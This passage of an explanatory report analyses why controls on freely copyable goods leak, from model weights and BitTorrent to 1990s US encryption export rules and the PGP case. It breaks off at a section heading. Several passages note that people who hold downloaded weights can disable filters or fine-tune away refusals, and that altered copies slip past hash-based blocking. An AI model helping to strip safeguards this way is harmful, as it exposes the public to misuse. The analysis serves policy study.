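# Why controls on freely copyable digital goods leak once released

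## What does it mean to control a digital good?

A digital good is anything of value that exists as a string of bits, such as a song, a film, a program or the file that holds a trained AI model. Governments and owners have long tried to decide who may have such goods. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to send strong encryption software abroad. Record companies and film studios pursued people who shared their works online, and many AI companies now keep their best models on their own machines. These efforts are all difficult because anyone with a working copy can make another.

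*Digital goods and the new economy* (Quah, 2003) lists five characteristics that distinguish digital goods from other goods. They are nonrival (one person's use takes nothing from another's), infinitely expansible (the number of copies can grow without limit), discrete (they come in whole units), aspatial (they have no single location) and recombinant (people can merge old ones into new ones). Files are hard to contain mostly because they are nonrival, infinitely expansible and aspatial.

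Goldfarb and Tucker (2017), in *Digital Economics*, compare sharing information to lighting one fire from another, which leaves the first burning as before. Bits are nonrival in the same way, and unless law or technology prevents it, anyone who holds them can reproduce them at almost no cost and with no loss of quality. Goldfarb and Tucker add that these properties matter more than a marginal cost of zero (the cost of making one more unit), which changes little by itself because a firm with no marginal cost still sets its price much as any other firm would. A cassette dubbed from another cassette sounded worse than its source, but a copied file loses nothing, so the thousandth copy can serve as a master just as well as the first.

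When a customs officer seizes a machine tool, there is one fewer abroad, and the buyer has to find another manufacturer. Deleting a file from a website also removes one copy, but anyone who still has a copy can replace it in minutes.

Digital technology can also make goods easier to control. Goldfarb and Tucker list cheaper tracking among its effects, alongside cheaper copying and transport, and they link the power to exclude people from a good to the power to observe what people do. Unlike a seller of videotapes, a streaming company knows what each subscriber plays.

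### Model weights and hosted access

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves, and as the product of a very resource-intensive process. The developer bears that expense once, and anyone who has the resulting file and enough computing power can run the model.

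An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells or gives away hosted access. Users send requests to machines run by the developer or a cloud provider and receive answers, but the weights stay on those machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range from fully private weights, through limited access for some users, to full download by anyone.

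"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan and colleagues point out that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for containment, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

A developer that offers a model only through hosted access can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that once the weights are published, the developer and the sites that distribute them can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already have. Those people can also pass their copies on, and by default the developer does not see what anyone does with the model. A hosted service can place a content filter between the user and the model, but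 users who download the weights can trivially disable such external safeguards, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Refusals that the developer trained into the model are somewhat harder to remove, but users can often do so by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data.

A licence can forbid particular uses, and many open-weight models have such a licence. Özcan and colleagues consider these terms hard to enforce, and cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

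A digital good is released when a usable copy passes to someone the developer cannot command. Publishing it is a release, and so is sending a copy under licence to a single outside laboratory. A leak is a release the developer did not authorise, as when someone shared the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 despite its access restrictions.

### Exports that never leave the building

An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. In the United States, the main rules for commercial and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. According to BIS (2020), whether a sender needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use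 it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and a chart that matches those numbers to countries. An item that falls under the regulations but is not on the list can usually go abroad without a licence, except to an embargoed country or a barred recipient.

The sender has to work all this out before sending. That design suits a manufacturer that takes orders, ships goods and can check each customer's name. It works much less well for a file on a public website, because the person who posts it has no particular recipient in mind and may never learn who copied it.

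Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for university staff, gives emails, spoken conversation, video sessions and downloads from the cloud as examples. The regulations also treat certain disclosures inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who holds only a foreign passport, the engineer has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that no physical item has to leave the United States, so letting someone view a screen or talking to them can be enough.

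The deemed-export rule covers technology (roughly, controlled know-how) and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a machine runs. The rule also does not apply to disclosures to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

A rule on encrypted files shows that the regulations control usable access to content rather than the movement of data. Sending unclassified technology or software across a border does not count as exporting it if the file is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and the company does not deliberately store it in any of a listed group of countries. But if the sender knows that sharing the password will open the file to a person who needs authorisation, the sender needs the same authorisation as for the file itself.

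The most important rule here for goods that people share openly is the published exclusion. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the version current in August 2026, unclassified technology or software is "published" when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it further. It can be published through subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences or public websites. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's reviewers also counts if the sender intends it to become public upon acceptance. Published items fall outside the regulations, so nobody needs a licence for them. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, notes that this exempts most open-source software.

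The exclusion has exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under control, and so do files posted online that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Regulators can therefore keep a rule in force over a file that is already public, whether or not the rule stops anybody from getting it.

For everything else, the outcome looks odd compared with the law on physical goods. A programmer may need a licence to email controlled source code to one customer abroad, but generally does not need one to post the same code publicly. The section also sets no express condition on who publishes, and it has no separate provision for a file that a thief or a careless employee has posted.

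Export controls also have an older weakness, unrelated to copying. A buyer who cannot get a product from the United States may get a comparable one elsewhere. Specialists call this foreign availability, and the Congressional Research Service warns in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that it may make controls ineffective.

### Takedown notices and BitTorrent

Copyright owners rely mostly on a different tool, the takedown notice, which is a formal demand that a website remove a file. In the United States it usually rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The rights holder identifies the work and the location of the copy. A site that removes the copy promptly keeps its legal protection against claims over what its users upload, so it has a strong reason to comply. The uploader can object through a counter-notice. The procedure depends on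 an operator who controls the place where the file is stored and wants to avoid a lawsuit.

BitTorrent distributes files without such an operator. It divides a file into small pieces. A person who wants the file obtains a short descriptor or link, from which the BitTorrent program gets a digital fingerprint for every piece. The program finds other people who have some of the pieces and downloads from many of them at once, while uploading the pieces it already has to others. Because it checks each piece against its fingerprint, a copy assembled from strangers matches the original bit for bit. The first uploader can disconnect once the others hold a full set between them.

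The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called BitTorrent a protocol "designed specifically to evade control by one party" in its 2024 report on open models. That may overstate the motive, since spreading the burden of uploading is reason enough for the design, but it describes the effect well. A notice to a website can get a link removed, but people who already have pieces of the file keep sharing them. Developers also use BitTorrent to release their own work. The NTIA's example is Mistral AI, a French company that published its model Mixtral 8x7B this way.

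### Five places to enforce a rule

A rule needs somebody or something to act on. For AI models there are five candidates, which can serve as control points.

The developer is the obvious point of control. Before release, it holds every copy of the file and can guard it, withhold it or offer hosted access instead. A rule aimed at the developer only has to bind a known company with an address and a bank account.

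A host is a site where people download the weights. Hugging Face, the central repository for open models, is the best-known example. A host can refuse a file, remove it or check who is asking for it, but it cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

Many people run models on computers rented from cloud providers. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish general cloud services, where customers rent machines and install what they like, from platforms such as Together and Amazon Bedrock, which offer particular models ready to run. Platform operators, unlike general cloud providers, automatically know which models their customers are using, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with them. No cloud provider can see a small model that someone runs on a laptop. The NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely than small ones to depend on commercial data centres,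 and it treats this as a factor in how well takedown requests can work.

The user is whoever runs the model. A state can forbid possession or use, and a developer can sue over a broken licence, but to enforce these rules each must first find out who has a copy and what that person is doing with it.

Hardware is the physical equipment the model needs, above all specialised chips. Unlike the weights, a chip is a rival good, and nobody can duplicate it as they would a file. Enforcement could mean restricting chip sales or building locks into chips so that they run only authorised files. Such locks are a form of copy protection, also called digital rights management (DRM), which covers any technical means of stopping people from copying or running a file without permission.

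### What "leak" can mean

People who say controls on digital goods leak may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a copy escapes, which is true as soon as one unauthorised party holds it. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and kept them to itself, it would have defeated the developer's security, but the public would be no closer to having the model.

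A stronger claim is that anyone who wants a copy can get one. For that to be true after a leak, somebody has to share the file, other people have to be able to find it, and copies have to survive attempts to remove them. People who get the file may still be unable to use it, since Kapoor and colleagues note that a lack of skill or the price of computing can be an obstacle even after a model's weights have become public in practice. Availability therefore comes in degrees, and a teenager with a laptop may face very different obstacles to running the same published file than a state laboratory does.

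The strongest claim is that the control has no effect at all. Testing this claim requires comparing what happens with the control to what would happen without it, including how many people never get a copy, how much later the rest get theirs, and how much effort it takes them. A control may delay a file's spread by a year even if the file eventually spreads everywhere. If a foreign rival sells something just as good, a control may achieve nothing even when no copy of the protected file leaks.

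Kapoor and colleagues make a similar comparison when they discuss the "marginal risk" of open-weight models, meaning the harm these models add beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already make possible. When they surveyed the research in early 2024, they found it insufficient to characterise that added risk for several kinds of misuse. The effect of a control is hard to measure for much the same reason, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A working download link proves that a file is available to people who can find and use it, but doesn't show how long the control delayed them.

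## Why is one leaked copy enough?

The claim that one escaped copy lets anyone who wants a copy get one needs an argument, and the best-known version is in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft. The paper used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies through which people share digital content, so the term covered friends copying each other's CDs and strangers swapping passwords by email. People now mostly use the word for hidden parts of the internet.

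The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
- People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

Suppose a record company sells a locked song to a million customers. One of the few experts among them breaks the lock, or someone copies the song before the company locks it. That person gives an unlocked copy to others, who need no skill to play it or pass it on. Even if the lock stops 999,999 of the customers from copying the song themselves, they can all get an unlocked copy.

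The technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model and noted that independent security experts had agreed on it for several years. The post speculated that the argument was getting so much attention partly because it came from Microsoft, which had previously favoured copy protection.

### Break once, break everywhere

Biddle and colleagues had their own phrase, "break once, break everywhere" (BOBE). Companies that sell copy protection expect somebody to break individual players or programs sooner or later, but they try to prevent a method that works on all of them. A system is BOBE-weak if a break that works on one player also works on every other player of that type, and BOBE-strong if the knowledge gained from one player is useless elsewhere. The encryption on DVDs was their standard example of a BOBE-weak system.

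Even with a BOBE-strong lock, someone who breaks a single player can unlock everything that player can play, and the unlocked files then work on any device. Making every lock different therefore slows the spread of lock-breaking tools but does nothing about unlocked files already in circulation.

Safety training in open-weight models has a similar weakness, since one person can fine-tune away a model's refusals and publish the result for others to use without repeating the work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a single modification of this kind can spread a compromised model to many users.

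### What a copying network needs

Biddle and colleagues listed five things that any copying network needs, and observed that most attempts to fight such networks aim to remove at least one of them. They were writing about songs, films and programs. The examples for model weights in this table were added for this report.

| Need | Songs around 2002 | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input: a way to add new files | Copying tracks from a CD | Somebody with access posts the file |
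| Transmission: a way to carry copies to users | Internet lines, or discs passed by hand | The same, with much larger files |
| Output: devices that can use the file | Almost any home computer | A computer with enough memory and processing power |
| Search: a way to find files | Web search engines and shared indexes | Hosting sites, forums and links |
| Storage: somewhere to keep files | Users' hard disks | Users' disks and rented servers |

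They thought the law could remove only the kind of search index that lets anyone in the world find a file on a stranger's computer. Such an index exposes the people who share, because a lawyer can also look up which computer holds a song. Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, ran its index centrally, which gave the courts an obvious target. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but its users could still see one another's internet addresses.

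Gnutella also suffered from free riding, meaning that most users downloaded files without offering any. Biddle and colleagues cited measurements in which a tiny fraction of the machines supplied most of the content. The network therefore depended on a small number of its millions of members, and rights holders could sue them.

If lawsuits did shut down every global index, Biddle and colleagues expected people to go back to sharing with friends, as they had with cassettes and floppy disks before the mid-1990s, but now with large hard disks and the internet. Students in a dormitory would share with each other and carry files to and from their other groups, such as family, old school friends and colleagues at a part-time job. If people used encryption and didn't share with strangers, it was hard to see how anyone could observe the copying. LWN's November 2002 report *Microsoft examines the Darknet*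 summarised the prediction as a split into smaller, interlinked groups of people who trust each other.

These private networks would usually be worse than a global one, because each user could see only what nearby friends had. A few friends could supply most of the current top 20, but an obscure recording might never turn up. Biddle and colleagues gave no measurements of how quickly files would move between groups, but promised a quantitative study in a later paper.

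Their conclusion is more conditional than its reputation suggests. They wrote that even sophisticated locks would be ineffective if copies could reach everybody instantly, but that even a BOBE-weak lock would work very well if people shared only within isolated groups, because somebody would have to break it again in every group. Real networks lie in between, so a lock's value depends on how fast files travel between groups.

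### The chance that somebody leaks

Suppose n people or firms each hold a copy of a file, and each leaks it in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that none of them leaks it that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a copy in a given year, a group of 1,000 holders has about a 63% chance of a leak within a year, and a group of ten has about a 1% chance. Over five years, the chances rise to about 99% and 5%. Holders in both groups are equally trustworthy, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the number of holders.

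The 0.1% is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses almost the same model to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. It bases its estimates of p on three scandals that insiders exposed, including the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed and the failings of the FBI's forensic laboratory. These estimates range from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. With 1,000 holders, the lower figure gives a yearly leak chance of 0.4% and the higher one about 22%.

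That range is too wide to support a confident forecast. Grimes calculated that, at his lowest estimate, a group of up to 1,257 people could keep the chance of exposure below 5% for ten years. At his highest estimate, the limit would be about 21. He deliberately assumed that a great many people knew each secret, which lowers the estimates. But he could study only secrets that came out, which he acknowledged may raise them. His model also leaves out theft by outsiders, one of the main worries for a company that holds valuable weights.

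Some holders are also more likely to leak than others. Suppose 999 careful holders each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, and one careless holder has a 20% chance. The group's yearly risk is about 71%. Cutting the group to ten, including the careless holder, lowers the risk to about 21%. Removing the careless holder as well lowers it to below 1%.

The holders' risks may also not be independent. Suppose all 1,000 holders keep their copies with one storage company, and a copy leaks only if that company suffers a breach. If the chance of a breach is 0.1%, so is the chance of a leak, because the holders are in effect a single holder. This arrangement is safer than storing the copies independently only if the company's risk of a breach is that low.

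### Getting every copy back

Recalling a file is the reverse problem, because enforcers must remove every copy to succeed. If 1,000 copies exist and enforcers remove each one independently with probability 0.99, their chance of removing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive. To have even odds of removing every copy, enforcers would need a success rate of about 99.93% on each.

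Early action changes the picture. With only ten copies in existence, the same 99% success rate gives a 90% chance of a complete recall.

This calculation again treats the copies as independent. A single decision can remove all 1,000 if they sit on one company's servers, but a complete recall is impossible if even one is on a disconnected drive that nobody knows about. The calculation also leaves out new copies. If ten copies survive and each produces 100 more before the next round of removals, the original thousand is restored, so enforcers would have to remove 99% of the stock in every round to hold the number steady.

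Files do disappear from circulation, however, when people lose interest. In *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009) followed 46,227 torrents, each a group of people sharing a particular file or set of files through BitTorrent, and found that 38% became unavailable within the first month. This was usually because the last seeder, a person sharing the complete file, had gone offline. In 86% of the torrents without a seeder, the remaining users could not assemble the whole file from the pieces they had.

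But the copies still exist after a torrent dies, because the seeders keep theirs when they leave. In 64% of torrents, the gaps in availability were temporary because earlier seeders came back. People who wanted a file during a gap could often get it by waiting, though some might have given up. A popular file with many seeders is much less likely to vanish, even for a week.

### How fast a terabyte travels

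A large AI model is a much bigger file than a song, but people can still copy it over the internet in hours. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At a tenth of that speed it takes about 22 hours, which is inconvenient but still practical.

If everyone who has the file gives it to one new person in each round, the number of copies doubles every time. Twenty doublings turn one copy into 1,048,576. At 2.2 hours a round, that takes less than two days.

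Real sharing is slower, because the calculation assumes that a million people have fast lines, a terabyte of free space and a wish to have the file, and that all of them pass it on. If only one recipient in ten passes it on, as free riding would suggest, reaching a million copies takes about 121 rounds, or eleven days on the same lines. Free riding makes the process about six times slower and the sharers easier to find, but the file still spreads.

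BitTorrent is faster than this model in one respect, because people start uploading pieces before they have the complete file. Users can also shrink the file through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits, which developers commonly use, to 4 cuts a terabyte to about 250 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The smaller file takes 33 minutes to send over the gigabit line.

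### Why fingerprints miss altered copies

A website can block a known file by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, so this method misses copies that have been changed even slightly. For example, saving a song at a different sound quality produces a file with a new hash, although a listener may not notice any difference.

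*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared hashes across the public models on Hugging Face and found that 1,182,818 of 5,688,779 files were exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded popular models unchanged. Blocking by hash would catch those re-uploads.

A search for the original's hash would miss most of the other versions. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned models, more than 99% of the models whose origin they could identify. A fine-tuned model may differ only slightly from its parent, and a quantized model may give nearly the same answers, but neither has the original's hash. Labels don't solve the problem either. *Learning From the Best* (2026), an analysis of popular models on Hugging Face, found no single standard marker for quantized models there, so the researchers had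 to search names and tags for words that suggested quantization.

A site can compare the contents more closely. Wang and colleagues lined up the numbers in two models and counted how many bits differed per number on average. Models with a common ancestor differed much less than unrelated ones, and a simple cut-off sorted pairs into related and unrelated with 93.5% accuracy.

That result is promising for files uploaded honestly, but the method compares models with the same shape and number format, so it does not cover quantized copies. Other comparisons might catch them, since *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that a quantized model and its original lie at almost the same distance from any other model. Wang and colleagues designed their method to save storage space and did not test it against people trying to hide a file's origin. Encrypting the file before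 uploading it defeats every comparison of this kind, because the site can no longer read the weights.

### Contraband that runs out

Smuggled physical goods also cross borders in large quantities, but customers use many of them up. One example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. When the United States banned nearly all CFC production and imports in 1996, Americans still owned more than 80 million older cars whose air conditioners ran on the gas. Each air conditioner needed two to three pounds, according to UIA's *Smuggling freon*. Owners could not copy the gas, so every refill had to come from existing stock or a new shipment.

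Border enforcement caught only some of the smuggled gas. The Minnesota Daily reported in the 1990s that authorities had by then seized 1.5 million pounds, while officials estimated that 20 million pounds had entered illegally in the previous year alone. If those had been 20 million copies of a file, the seizures would have been pointless. But the smugglers had to keep bringing in more gas, which gave investigators new shipments, invoices and brokers to follow.

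The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) credits an American task force against CFC smuggling with 119 convictions and guilty pleas between 1998 and mid-2003, and describes the prosecutions as an effective deterrent. Smugglers moved into developing countries, and a Chinese trader was still offering mislabelled CFCs in 2005. By then, however, China was closing the factories that made them, under an agreement that paid for the closures. A leaked file can't be cut off at the source in this way, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

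Some leaks are useful only if they are constantly renewed. Biddle and colleagues described satellite television systems that changed their decryption keys every few seconds, so a leaked key was useful only if people could pass it on before the broadcaster replaced it. A film or a set of model weights doesn't expire like that. Weights may lose value as better models appear, but they can still do everything they could do on the day they leaked.

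### Secrets held by a few

The 2002 argument does not show that closed weights must leak. Biddle and colleagues used "widely distributed" to mean sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and they explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. A closed-weight model can have millions of users while only a few employees hold the file. With so few holders, the leak formula gives a low risk, at least if each holder is careful.

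If the weights do leak, how far they spread depends on the other two assumptions. People who have the file must want to share it, and a spy agency may not. People sharing it also need connections fast enough to send it.

The largest models also fit the list of five needs less well than songs do. Biddle and colleagues could assume that users had a device to play music on. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the demands of running the largest open-weight models concentrate some of the risk among well-resourced actors. Quantization and cheaper hardware lower this barrier, and renting a machine avoids it.

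The paper's case against locks is also in tension with its advice to sellers. Biddle and colleagues argue that protection has failed once an unlocked copy is circulating, yet they end by advising sellers to compete with illegal copying on convenience and low cost. They thought that only very determined or price-sensitive users would download a film illegally when they could rent it for a few dollars. But if convenience decides what people do, a law that makes illegal copies slower to get, riskier or harder to find can change behaviour while the copies remain available.

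Freedom to Tinker's *DMCA, and Disrupting the Darknet* (2005) agreed with the lawyer Fred von Lohmann that the DMCA and copy protection had completely failed to keep material off the darknet. But it also discussed other commentators' suggestion that the law might still help by raising the cost and difficulty of using the darknet. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that when hosting sites remove a model's weights, they significantly hinder many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

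How much that barrier helps depends on what the owner or government fears. A record company does very well if it turns nine out of ten would-be pirates into customers. But if the danger is that one capable group could build a weapon with a model's help, stopping nine groups out of ten still leaves a tenth that has the file and could build the weapon.

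## What happened when the United States controlled the export of encryption?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies used it, and the United States put all of it on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods that need an export licence. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

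Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that munitions licences suited commercial software badly. Exporters had to name the final customer, but software companies often sold through resellers who did not know who the buyers were or would not say. Approval took weeks or months, which was often longer than a company allowed for buying even a major system. Under the law, officials could refuse a licence even if the refusal would not stop the buyer from getting similar equipment. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

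In the 1970s academics began to publish research on encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on such research. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the agency. Diffie and Landau argue that export rules then became a remarkably effective substitute for legal limits. Officials could use the rules to discourage companies from building encryption into products, even though they could not stop people from publishing the mathematics.

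### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products would get quick export approval if they used one of two RSA algorithms with a key no longer than 40 bits.

Someone without the key to an encrypted message can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 5,500 years, and every 128-bit key about 2.6 × 10²⁵ years. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, used 56-bit keys.

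A month was far too short to protect a company's product plans or personnel files. But the deal carried risks for the NSA too. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. When few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and the equipment records it. If even a few percent of the world's messages were encrypted, however weakly, they would fill the interceptors' disks. The NSA therefore had reason to care about how many people routinely used encryption, as well as the strongest program a determined person could find.

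The export limit also weakened products sold inside the United States. Diffie and Landau give three reasons:

- A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products that it could export.
- Security works best when engineers build it in from the start, which makes it hard to add strong encryption later for the home market alone.
- Two versions of a product cost more than one and have to work with each other, and the stronger version tells foreign customers that they are getting second best.

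Companies would have borne these costs if American customers had demanded strong security, but Diffie and Landau concede that most did not.

### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In 1991 a bill in the US Senate included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read users' messages. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, feared that strong encryption would soon be illegal. He later told a federal court, in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, that he wrote a free program for encrypting email and released it before the measure was defeated. The program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used keys far longer than the export rules allowed.

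In June 1991, somebody posted the encryption program PGP to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and the program soon spread abroad. Its author, Philip Zimmermann, consistently denied putting it on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

The US Customs Service investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years. When he returned from a speaking tour in November 1994, officers detained him at Dulles airport near Washington and questioned him without a lawyer, although he asked for one. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charges and refused to explain why.

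His lead defence lawyer offered some possible reasons in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or prosecutors might not have wanted to risk a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export. They might also have feared that a court would strike down the export law altogether. Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that anyone who did so would probably face prosecution.

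The investigation did not get any copies back. In *Author's preface to the book*, written for the printed edition of PGP's source code, Zimmermann (1995) said he thought the press coverage had made the program more popular. Programmers around the world had also been improving it since 1991, and by late 1994 very little of his original code remained. Even if Customs had deleted every copy of the first version, the later versions would have survived.

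The law still frightened people. Zimmermann thanked many contributors in the preface but left out Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0, because Finney lived in the United States, where prosecutors could easily have reached him. PGP has since become a common comparison in disputes over software controls, including the one over a June 2026 order on models from the AI company Anthropic.

### The book and the floppy disk

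Zimmermann and MIT Press tested whether the government would try to stop a book. In January 1995 the publisher asked the State Department to confirm that it could export the complete source code of PGP on paper. The publisher had chosen a font that both people and scanners could read. Anyone could scan the pages and run the text through a compiler, which turns source code into a program, to get a working copy of PGP.

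The department did not reply. MIT Press sent a second letter saying it would go ahead unless it heard back, and published the book that March for $55. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on whether the rules covered the book. He had predicted in the preface that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of a book anyone could find in a library.

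In 1997 the company Zimmermann had founded used the same method for version 5.0. It printed the source code as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe, coordinated from Norway, scanned the pages, corrected the scanning errors and released a working international edition.

Phil Karn, an American engineer, went to court because the State Department treated source code on disk differently from the same code on paper. The department had told him that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by the security specialist Bruce Schneier with source code printed in it. When he then asked about a floppy disk containing essentially the same code, it classified the disk as a defence article, which needed an export licence.

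The federal district court in Washington sided with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It applied a test under which a law that restricts speech only incidentally can stand if it furthers an important government interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. In the court's view, officials restricted the disk because they believed its machine-readable code would make it easier for foreign intelligence services to encrypt their messages, not because they objected to any ideas on it. Karn argued that the same algorithms were already widely available abroad, but the court called that a foreign policy dispute and declined to resolve it.

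The distinction between the disk and the printed code made some sense, since typing or scanning a long program takes time and introduces mistakes, though only the first person abroad had to do it. Karn later went back to the court under new regulations, and it ordered a hearing on whether the two differed for someone who wanted a working encryption system.

### The rule changes from 1996 to 2000

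During these disputes, the Clinton administration looked for a way to allow strong encryption and still read the messages. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system in which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. The government adopted it as a standard, but few customers wanted it.

The administration then tied exports to a similar idea called key recovery, in which a product lets someone other than its users obtain the key. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department. Manufacturers could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. Many of the munitions conditions stayed in force, and some of the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce. Diffie and Landau write that this gave people the impression that little of substance would change.

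| Date | Exports the government allowed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Software with 40-bit keys | Only approved algorithms qualified for quick approval |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, for two years | The manufacturer had to promise key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones for groups such as banks, insurers, health organisations and foreign subsidiaries of US companies | One review of each product, with limits on destinations |
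| January 2000 | Products of any key length for non-government users, and "retail" products for foreign governments too | One review of each product and reports on many sales, with no exports to embargoed countries |
| October 2000 | Sales to 23 countries, including all EU members, mostly without distinguishing government buyers from others | The exporter still had to submit the product for review, but generally no longer had to wait 30 days |

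The administration announced the biggest change in September 1999 and issued the rules on 14 January 2000. Key length then stopped being a major factor. People could post publicly available source code without a prior review, though they had to notify the Commerce Department.

Exporters still had plenty to do under these rules. *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reported that the 30-day reviews could take two months or more. A company that offered certain non-retail software online had to screen out foreign government organisations and downloaders in prohibited countries. A year later, the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) still described advance reviews, reports on sales and licences for sales to foreign governments as the three parts of American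 policy.

The definition of "retail" shows which sales the government most wanted to control. A retail product sold widely, needed little customisation or support, and was not meant for protecting large communications networks. Diffie and Landau point out that national communication systems are the main target of American intelligence. Equipment for these systems also has few sellers and identifiable buyers, which makes licensing practical.

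### Bernstein and Junger

Many people remember the end of the controls as a free-speech victory won in court, and they usually have Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit in mind. Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm online. He sued in 1995, arguing that requiring a licence to publish source code was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts rarely allow such rules.

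He won in the district court, and in May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. The regulations gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, set no firm deadlines for settling disputes between agencies or deciding appeals, and did not let rejected applicants go to court. The dissenting judge thought that most people use encryption code to protect their messages rather than to express anything, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

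This ruling bound the government for only a few months, if at all. The district court had barred officials from applying the regulations to Bernstein himself, and that order was on hold during the appeal. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. The larger panel never heard the case. Diffie and Landau write that the court declared it moot because of the new regulations, while the Congressional Research Service reports that the court sent it back to the original three judges to reconsider under those regulations. In February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein in writing that he could post his code.

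Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need licences for the programs. He sued and lost in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

That opinion stood, but it did not strike down the regulations. The judges said that national security might still justify restricting code if the government could show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. They sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations. Neither ruling gave people a general right to export encryption software.

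### Why the government gave way

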